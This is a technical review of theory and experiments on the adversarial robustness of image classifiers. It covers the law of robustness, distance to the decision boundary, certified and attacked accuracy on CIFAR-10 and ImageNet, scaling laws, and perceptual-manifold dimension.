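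| Parameters $p$ | Lipschitz constant at least | Most that a score of 1 can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | distance 0.018 |
| 1.5 million | 10 | distance 0.1 |
| 154 million | 1 | distance 1 |

With proven constants, the law gives no useful bound at this size. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives an explicit version that divides the right-hand side by 512 and multiplies $p$ by a logarithm, which is about 18 under generous assumptions. For a model with 50,000 parameters that fits coin-flip labels exactly, this version requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 0.026. But any function that takes the values $+1$ and $-1$ at two inputs $\sqrt2$ apart already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.4. The explicit bound exceeds 1.4 only when $n$ is above about nine million, so the law is better read as a statement about scaling.

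The scaling cannot be improved much. Random points on a sphere are almost all at least 1 apart, so we can fit any labels by placing a smooth bump of height $y_i$ and radius 1 at each training input. This function has a bounded Lipschitz constant and takes $N(n+1)$ parameters. Projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions first uses fewer parameters but makes the function steeper, which is consistent with the law.

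The factor $\sqrt n$ comes from isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops that assumption and obtains a lower bound of order $\sqrt{N/p}$, which is only about 1 when $p = N$. Peter shows that a weaker condition, allowing heavier tails, preserves the full rate as long as $p$ is at most a few times $N$.

### Does the law apply to real networks?

In a discussion they called highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10 to 90 percent at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95 percent at about 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and if its digits have an effective dimension of 15 to 150, the law implies that a robust network needs between 1 and 10 million parameters. By similar reasoning, a robust ImageNet classifier would need 10 to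 100 billion parameters, while the largest robustly trained networks at the time had at most a billion.

The predictions depend heavily on the assumed dimension. They also assume that the network fits noise, and MNIST has very little. Bubeck and Sellke suggested counting as noise the few percent of digits that are hard to classify. The law of robustness does not apply if training stops before the network fits the noise.

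Having many parameters does not guarantee smoothness either. Peter cites work by Bombari and co-authors on random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the last layer. In their setting, these models stay sensitive to small changes in the input however many parameters they have.

For vulnerability, the more serious limitation is that the law does not bound the distance to the boundary. A small Lipschitz constant guarantees that a confident input is far from the boundary, but a large one does not prove that any input is close. Suppose every input has a first coordinate above 0.5 or below $-0.5$, and the network outputs $1000x_1$, cut off at $-1$ and 1. Its Lipschitz constant, which is its steepest slope anywhere, is 1,000 because of the region around $x_1 = 0$. No inputs lie in that region, and every input is at least 0.5 from the boundary.

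### Expected distance to the boundary

To close this gap, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replaced the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the boundary, which they call class stability and write $S(f)$. Their main result concerns a finite set $F$ of two-label classifiers, with $\ln|F| \geq N$, on inputs that satisfy isoperimetry. Suppose that every classifier in $F$ has a true error rate of at least $R^*$. With high probability, any of them whose training error is at most $R^* - \varepsilon$ has

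$$S(f) < \max\left\{\frac{C}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{c\,\ln|F|}{Nn}},\;\; \sqrt{\frac{8c}{n}\ln\frac{2C}{\varepsilon}}\right\}$$

for some constant $C$, provided that $N$ is large enough. This is an upper limit on distance, so it does prove closeness. The restriction to finite sets is mild, because a network with $p$ weights stored as 32-bit numbers has at most $2^{32p}$ versions, which makes $\ln|F|$ at most $22p$.

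The proof shows that a classifier whose inputs are far from the boundary on average agrees with a smooth function on most inputs. An input's distance to the boundary changes by at most 1 per unit of movement, so by isoperimetry it is close to its average $S$ for most inputs. Any two inputs that have different labels and are each at least $S/2$ from the boundary are at least $S/2$ apart, and their outputs differ by 2. On the inputs at least $S/2$ from the boundary, the classifier therefore agrees with a function whose Lipschitz constant is at most $4/S$. By Bubeck and Sellke's argument, $4/S$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{Nn/\ln|F|}$, which bounds $S$ from above. The inputs closer than $S/2$ are rare and produce the second term.

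(The proof of the sharper form shown here treats the distance as negative on one side of the boundary and claims that it still changes by at most 1 per unit. The argument draws a straight line between two inputs, which may leave the set of possible inputs if that set is a sphere. The rate is never more than 2, however, so only the constants are affected.)

For the simplest isoperimetric data, Gaussian inputs of typical length 1, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits the average distance of a classifier that uses both labels equally often to $0.8/\sqrt n$, or 0.014 for $n = 3072$. This limit holds however many parameters the classifier has, so von Berg and colleagues' conclusion that a high average distance requires many more parameters than training examples is misleading for such data. Their new limit is never lower than the Gaussian one, because $\ln|F|$ is at least $N$. On such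 data, it can add information only about classifiers that give one label to almost every input and fit the noisy exceptions in tiny regions.

The result is more informative when the data form several separate clusters that each satisfy isoperimetry. Von Berg and colleagues say it extends to this case. The average distance can then be comparable to the length of the inputs. Ignoring constants, a classifier that fits noise and has average distance $S$ needs at least $NnS^2$ parameters, which is about 1.5 million for $S = 0.1$ and data of CIFAR-10's size.

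For infinite families of networks, von Berg and colleagues prove an upper limit only on the average score divided by the Lipschitz constant. This ratio is a lower bound on the average distance, so limiting it does not show that the boundary is close, and the original gap remains for these families. In the earlier example with $1000x_1$, the ratio is 0.001, but every input is at least 0.5 from the boundary.

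### What happened in wider networks

Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, varying the width from 128 to 2,048 units. They also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. All the networks they compared had at least 99 percent training accuracy. To estimate $S$, they attacked each input with increasingly large perturbations until its predicted label changed, and averaged the distances.

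The average distance from inputs to the decision boundary rose with network width and then levelled off, much as test accuracy did. Standard measures based on the size of the weights did not follow this pattern. The distance also rose with width in networks whose units output only 0 or 1, for which the Lipschitz constant is useless.

These results agree with the theorem but do not test it closely. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the distance, so it cannot explain why wider networks would reach larger distances. It also assumes label noise, and the standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 labels contain little. The fully connected CIFAR-10 networks also had a test accuracy of only about 50 percent.

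Another experiment used Gaussian inputs in 784 dimensions and a linear task, and varied how concentrated the data were. When the variance was small enough for $c$ to stay moderate, the average distance again rose with width and levelled off. At larger variances, it fell in the widest networks. Von Berg and colleagues would need to test more widths and harder tasks to confirm this pattern.

### Learning a classifier with little data near its boundary

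A network's parameter count does not determine whether training will find a boundary far from the data. In *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) designed an algorithm guaranteed to find one when the inputs are standard Gaussian. They define the boundary volume at radius $r$ as the probability that an input lies within $r$ of the boundary, and compare the algorithm with all classifiers whose boundary volume is at most $Kr$ at every radius. For two equally common labels, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that $K$ is at least about 0.8, the value for a hyperplane through the centre. An intersection of $m$ half-spaces has $K$ of order $\sqrt{\log m}$.

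Earlier algorithms could match the accuracy of the best classifier in this class, but the boundary of the classifier they returned could pass close to almost every input. These algorithms fit a polynomial to the labels and classify inputs by its sign. For example, the sign of the product $x_1x_2\cdots x_{100}$ changes at 100 different hyperplanes. About 55 percent of Gaussian inputs lie within 0.01 of at least one of these hyperplanes, while 0.8 percent lie that close to any given one.

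Lange and colleagues want a polynomial that varies little within distance $r$ of a typical input. Computing its exact maximum and minimum there is NP-hard, so they give the polynomial an extra variable $a$ and require

$$\|\nabla_x Q(x,a)\| \leq \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}(x,a).$$

Under this condition, moving the input by some distance cannot raise $Q$ by more than increasing $a$ by the same amount. All values of $Q(\cdot, 0)$ within $r$ of $x$ therefore lie between $Q(x,-r)$ and $Q(x,r)$. The algorithm keeps the average width of this interval below a multiple of $Kr$ while fitting the labels. It then turns the polynomial into a classifier by comparing it with a random threshold between 0 and 1. The label can change near $x$ only if the threshold falls inside the interval, and the probability of that is at most the interval's width. (The full algorithm relaxes the condition slightly and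 combines several thresholds. GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model from OpenAI, proposed the extra variable.)

The resulting classifier has boundary volume $O(Kr)$ and an error rate at most $\varepsilon$ above the best in the class. This holds for arbitrary labels, but the error rate is high if no classifier in the class fits them well. For small $r$, the running time is about $n^{K^2/\varepsilon^2}$, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. This nearly matches the known lower bounds for learning the class without any robustness, so requiring robustness adds almost nothing to the running time. But the running time is prohibitive, since the exponent is about 100 for $K = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The algorithm also produces thresholded polynomials, so its guarantee doesn't apply to networks trained by gradient descent.

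Lange and colleagues contrast this with another 2026 method, testable sanitization, which repairs an existing classifier without assuming anything about the data. The repaired classifier resists only changes about $\sqrt n$ times smaller than those the original was supposed to resist, and this loss is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors, without assumptions about the data.

### How ordinary error and boundary susceptibility combine

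Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, asked how low the error rate under attack can be when labels are uncertain. They measured every error rate relative to the Bayes classifier, which always chooses the more probable label. Let $\mathcal{E}_0(f)$ be a classifier's excess error without an attack, $\mathcal{E}_r(f)$ its excess error when an adversary can move inputs by up to $r$, and $B_r(f)$ its boundary volume, which they call boundary susceptibility. For every two-label classifier and every distribution,

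$$\tfrac12\big(\mathcal{E}_0(f) + B_r(f)\big) \;\leq\; \mathcal{E}_r(f) \;\leq\; \mathcal{E}_0(f) + B_r(f).$$

Reducing one of the two terms can increase the other. Suppose the more probable label inside a narrow strip of width $h$ differs from the one on both sides. A classifier that ignores the strip makes extra errors there, while one that follows it has two more pieces of boundary, each with a susceptible zone of width about $r$ around it. If the probability of a label changes at a bounded rate, it can differ from one half by only about $h$ inside the strip, so ignoring the strip adds about $h^2$ to the total, while following it adds about $r$. For $r = 0.01$, it is better to ignore strips narrower than about 0.1.

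To turn this into rates, Zhang and colleagues assume that the inputs fill the cube $[0,1]^n$ with a density bounded above and away from zero. Two parameters describe the labels: $\beta$ measures how smoothly the label probability varies, and a larger $\alpha$ means that fewer inputs have a probability near one half. When $\alpha\beta < 1$, the lowest excess error that any method can guarantee from $N$ examples is of order

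$$N^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+n)} + r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}.$$

The first term is the usual error from learning with limited data. The second remains even if the distribution is known exactly, and it is proportional to $r$ when $\alpha\beta > 1$. If smoothness differs between directions, the least smooth direction alone determines the second term.

A classifier with the best possible ordinary rate can therefore have a worse rate under attack than the best achievable. In one dimension with $\beta = 1$, $\alpha = 1/2$ and $r = N^{-1/2}$, the best excess error under attack is of order $N^{-3/8}$. If the classifier must also have the best possible ordinary rate, this rises to $N^{-1/3}$. With a million examples, the second error is about 1.8 times the first, ignoring constants.

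Images violate the assumption that the data fill the cube. Even if the assumption held, the first term would be useless, because with $n = 3072$ and the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, a million examples reduce it by less than 1 percent. The theory suits problems with few features. For example, Zhang and colleagues used three measurements of cell nuclei from a breast-cancer dataset of 569 cases. Their method fits local polynomials and chooses how much to smooth by measuring errors under attack. Its test error, averaged over 17 attack sizes, was 6.4 percent, compared with 6.8 percent for a neural network trained adversarially with PGD.

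## How do the bounds compare with the distances that attacks and certificates measure?

We can compare the theoretical ceilings on robust accuracy with what trained networks achieve for a fixed size of change, such as an l2 distance of 0.5. Robust accuracy, which experimenters report, is the share of test images that a network labels correctly under every change up to that size. Attacks give an upper limit on a network's robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower limit. The theoretical ceilings depend on assumptions about the data.

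### Accuracy under attack

The usual test is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks, including improved versions of PGD, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues use it in *RobustBench* to rank published networks. They exclude defences that use randomness, run an optimisation loop or have zero gradients, since these often make attacks fail without removing the errors. They also accept attacks tailored to one network if these lower its score. Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack. In their tutorial, one CIFAR-10 network has 58 percent robust accuracy on 50 images under plain PGD and 52 percent under two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

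For l-infinity changes of $8/255$ on CIFAR-10, the best network in their tables has a robust accuracy of 73.71 percent, compared with 49.25 percent for a standard adversarially trained network from 2019. For l2 changes of 0.5, the best score is 84.97 percent, up from 69.24 percent in 2019. On ImageNet the usual l-infinity limit is $4/255$, and the best score is 59.68 percent. Ordinary networks score zero in all three tests. The newest entries date from 2024, so higher scores may exist.

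### Certified accuracy

The highest certified accuracies at an l2 radius of 0.5 come from combining randomized smoothing with diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) uses the diffusion model itself as the base classifier. The model reconstructs each noisy copy of an image once for every label and predicts the label with the best reconstruction. This certifies 70.7 percent of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 43 percent for Cohen and colleagues' original method. The result has a standard error of about 2 percentage points because it comes from only 512 test images. Certifying each image takes at least a hundred million evaluations of the network.

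Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, use the diffusion model only to clean up the noisy copies before an ordinary classifier labels them. The cleaned copies differ slightly from real photographs, so the researchers train the classifier on the noise patterns where this difference misleads it most. They certified 74 percent of ImageNet images and 62.8 percent of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5. The ImageNet figure comes from only 100 images and has a standard error of more than 4 points. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) also improves on earlier diffusion-based certificates, by up to 6.4 points on CIFAR-10, with much less computation.

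The next table compares these scores with the estimated ceilings for classifiers with an error rate of about 5 percent. The lower end of each range applies only if the errors fall on ambiguous images.

| Images and largest change | Estimated ceiling | Best under attack | Best certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 92–94% | 85.0% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 91–94% | 73.7% | – |
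| ImageNet, l2 0.5 | – | – | 74% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | – | 59.7% | – |

ImageNet has no entry for the ceiling because the published estimates of the concentration function are for small images. The two certified figures are not directly comparable, because an l2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over an image alters each pixel value by 0.009 in CIFAR-10 but by only 0.0013 in ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, the scores of 85.0 and 70.7 percent belong to different classifiers, but part of the difference comes from the certificate itself. With noise of $\sigma = 0.25$, a classifier must label 97.7 percent of an image's noisy copies correctly to certify a radius of 0.5. If it labels 95 percent correctly, the certified radius is only 0.41, even if the nearest error is much further away.

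Lipschitz networks get their certificates from the margin instead of from sampling, so they need a tight limit on how fast the scores can change. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, build networks mainly from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths, so the product of the layers' rates of change is 1 however deep the network is. To let neighbouring pixels interact, they shift parts of the image by one position. They prove that shifts, with or without a change of sign, are the only convolutions that preserve all distances when the image has a single channel and wraps around at its edges.

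Their best network certified 55.8 percent of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.42. On ImageNet, a version with two billion parameters certified 22.4 percent at radius 1, compared with 64 percent for Hedayatnia and colleagues' smoothed classifier. Unlike a smoothing certificate, a Lipschitz certificate needs only one pass through the network and has no chance of being wrong. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) argue that a decade of such designs has narrowed the gap between measured and guaranteed robustness.

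One common way to certify against l-infinity changes is to convert an l2 certificate, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits this method with state-of-the-art guarantees. But covering l-infinity changes of $8/255$ on CIFAR-10 takes an l2 radius of 1.74, the length of a change of $8/255$ in every value. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 46.6 percent of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1, which covers l-infinity changes of only $4.6/255$. On ImageNet, covering $4/255$ would take an l2 radius of 6.1, and their certified accuracy had already fallen to 29 percent at radius 3.

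### How much of the gap the ceilings explain

The best l-infinity network labels 93.68 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and AutoAttack lowers its accuracy by 20.0 percentage points. The best l2 network's accuracy falls from 95.54 to 84.97 percent, a loss of 10.6 points. How much of these losses would concentration of measure impose on any classifier with the same error rate?

The l-infinity network's error rate is 6.3 percent, so its ceilings need adjusting. If the images were Gaussian along the direction Prescott and colleagues' half-space uses, a half-space holding 6.3 percent of images would grow to hold about 7.8 percent. Interpolating between Zhang and Evans's limits for error rates of about 5 and 8 percent gives a ceiling of roughly 87 percent. For l2, the unadjusted estimates are close enough.

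| Share of CIFAR-10 images | l2 0.5 | l-infinity 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without an attack | 4.5% | 6.3% |
| Further loss that concentration imposes | 0.7–3.3% | 1.5–6.6% |
| Remaining loss under attack | 7.3–9.9% | 13.4–18.5% |

By these estimates, concentration explains between 7 and 33 percent of the accuracy that the best networks lose under attack. The true share is probably nearer the low end, because the searches used to compute the ceilings can miss regions that expand more slowly. If AutoAttack missed some errors, the networks lose more accuracy than measured, and the explained share is even smaller.

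### Scaling up adversarial training

Larger networks and more data might close the remaining gap. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. They described the loss under attack with the formula

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

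where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. They let $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the synthetic images, so they could also extrapolate to a perfect image generator.

The formula implied that the previous record holder was too large for its training budget. A network less than a third of its size scored about a point higher with the same budget, and a larger run reached 73.71 percent, the highest score in the l-infinity ranking.

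However, the fitted curves level off near 90 percent robust accuracy even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors available in 2024. The 90 percent limit is an extrapolation for one training method and one family of networks, so a different method could have a different limit.

### Images that also fool people

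To find out why the curves level off, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the altered images. The people got about 64 percent right on average, and GPT-4 got 44 percent right. The people's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on the unaltered versions.

They classed 727 of the altered images as invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. An image was valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. For 39 percent of the invalid images, most labellers agreed with the network on a different label. An altered horse, for example, might look like another animal. Under the error-region definition, the network would be right about such an image, but the benchmark counts its answer as an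 error.

Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.7 to 79.5 percent and removes up to 7.3 points from the 20.0-point loss. Subtracting the loss that concentration imposes as well leaves 6 to 11 points, or more if the network had misclassified some of the invalid images before the attack.

If people labelled all the other test images correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46 percent, close to where the scaling curves level off. This figure does not measure human robustness, because the AutoAttack changes were optimized to fool the network, and an attack aimed at people might fool them more often. The sample is also small, and the labellers knew the purpose of the study. But Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which small l2 changes to ImageNet photographs misled people, especially when the attack targeted a robust network.

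### How large is the set of images a network is confident about?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look for the cause of vulnerability in the network instead of the data. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a label as the set of all inputs to which it gives that label with more than 90 percent confidence. They hypothesize that this set fills so much of the input space that every image lies close to it.

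To sample the set, they start from an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient that raises the label's probability, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They stop when the probability passes 90 percent. They use up to a million such samples to estimate the set's dimension in two ways.

The participation ratio measures how many directions the samples vary in. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the variances along the principal components, it equals

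$$\frac{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_n^2}.$$

Equal variance in ten directions and none in the others gives 10. Variances of 9 and 1 in two directions give only 1.2, because the first direction has most of the variance.

The nearest-neighbour method estimates dimension by comparing each sample's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the second neighbour is more than 10 percent further away than the first with probability $1.1^{-d}$. This probability is 15 percent for $d = 20$ and practically zero for $d = 500$. The method underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is enormous, so the values for networks are lower bounds.

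| Set of images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network, one label | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks, one label | about 250 | at least 150 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | about 20 | – |
| Ordinary ImageNet network, one label | over 130,000 of 150,528 | – |

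CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave similar results. Its participation ratio was over 135,000 for "a photo of a bedroom" and about the same for a meaningless string of letters. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call the difference between networks and people "exponential misalignment".

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, although none had been trained to have them. In a network with 43 percent robust accuracy, the participation ratio ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000 depending on the label, and all the samples looked like noise. In one with 71 percent, the ratio was between 80 and 140 for deer, dog and horse, and some of the samples were recognisable animals. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

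### The toy theory and its limits

Salvatore and colleagues explain the link between dimension and distance with a simple model. They replace the perceptual manifold with a filled ellipsoid that extends in $d$ of the $n$ dimensions, and place its centre at random in the cube $[0,1]^n$. The mean squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is then approximately

$$\frac{n-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\frac d6} - R\right\}^2,$$

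where $R$ is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The first term arises because two random numbers between 0 and 1 have a mean squared difference of $1/6$. In the $n-d$ dimensions where the ellipsoid has no width, nothing reduces this difference. In the other $d$ dimensions, the point is typically $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers about $R$ of that distance.

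For $n = 3072$ and $d = 20$, the distance is about 22.6, the same as between two random points. For $d = 3072$ and semi-axes between 6 and 30, simulations give a squared distance of about 50, or a distance of 7.1. (The formula gives a squared distance of only 11, because it treats the ellipsoid as a ball and so ignores its short axes.)

The model shows how a large set can be close to everything, but it doesn't reproduce adversarial distances. An l-infinity change of $8/255$ has an l2 length of at most 1.74, a quarter of the distance to the full-dimensional ellipsoid. High dimension alone also doesn't make a set close. If $R$ is close to zero, the two terms add up to about $n/6$ for every $d$, so a tiny full-dimensional ball is about as far away as a single point.

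The measured dimensions also depend on the sampling method. If a network needs only a slight change to become confident about a noise image, the samples are still almost pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, and the ordinary network's ratio is 3,060. That network does confidently label noise as a cat or a truck, which no person would do, but its ratio mostly describes the starting images. A high participation ratio and a short distance from noise are therefore partly the same observation. Salvatore and colleagues did check that, across networks, distances from photographs of other classes rise and fall with distances from noise. The distances from photographs are more relevant to adversarial examples.

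The fixed threshold of 90 percent confidence also selects a more extreme set of images in robust networks, which could by itself change the measured dimension. Ordinary networks often exceed 95 percent confidence on real photographs, but robust ones typically have a confidence of 60 to 70 percent on the photographs they classify correctly.

### A limit that belongs to the network

If these sets do cause vulnerability, they limit robustness in a different way from the isoperimetric ceilings. A ceiling holds for every classifier with a given error rate, whereas the size of a perceptual manifold depends on the network, and another network with the same accuracy could have a much smaller one. This fits Pal and colleagues' theorem that a robust classifier's safe inputs must occupy a tiny volume for at least one class. A better network could also avoid the 7 to 18 points of loss that concentration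 leaves unexplained on CIFAR-10, apart from those due to invalid images.

However, shrinking the sets would not guarantee robustness. An attack only has to make a wrong label the most probable one, which can happen at a confidence far below 90 percent. An attacker moving from a photograph of a dog to the set of images classified as cats with high confidence has to cross the decision boundary first, and that boundary may be very close to the photograph even when the set is far away.

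### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that images contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label. A network trained only for accuracy uses these patterns, and a small change to an image can replace the pattern of one class with that of another. In their best-known experiment, they altered images slightly so that a network gave them a chosen wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. The new network classified ordinary test images far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained information about the real classes.

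Salvatore and colleagues object that accepting such features gives up on making machine vision resemble human vision. That objection concerns the goal and isn't evidence about the cause. They also argue that fragile features alone would not explain why robust networks have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds. But a network that ignores faint patterns has to rely on larger ones, such as the outline of an animal. Noise images then have to change much more, and in fewer directions, before the network becomes confident. The fragile-features account therefore also predicts that robust networks will have lower-dimensional manifolds.

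Both accounts could be partly right. Networks with random weights have learned no features, yet their decision boundaries lie close to their inputs, so fragile features cannot be the only reason for a close boundary. But the size of a region does not explain why adversarial changes can teach a new network something about real photographs.

Experiments that change one proposed cause at a time would distinguish between the accounts better than comparisons of existing networks. One could train a network, without adversarial training, to have low confidence on noise until its perceptual manifolds were as low-dimensional as those of robust networks. If AutoAttack still fooled it as easily as before, low dimension could not be what makes robust networks robust. One could also remove the faint patterns from the training images and train in the ordinary way. If the fragile-features account is right,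 robustness should rise, even if the network remained confident about large regions of noise. In both experiments, the samples should start from photographs as well as noise, and the confidence threshold should match each network's typical confidence on real images.
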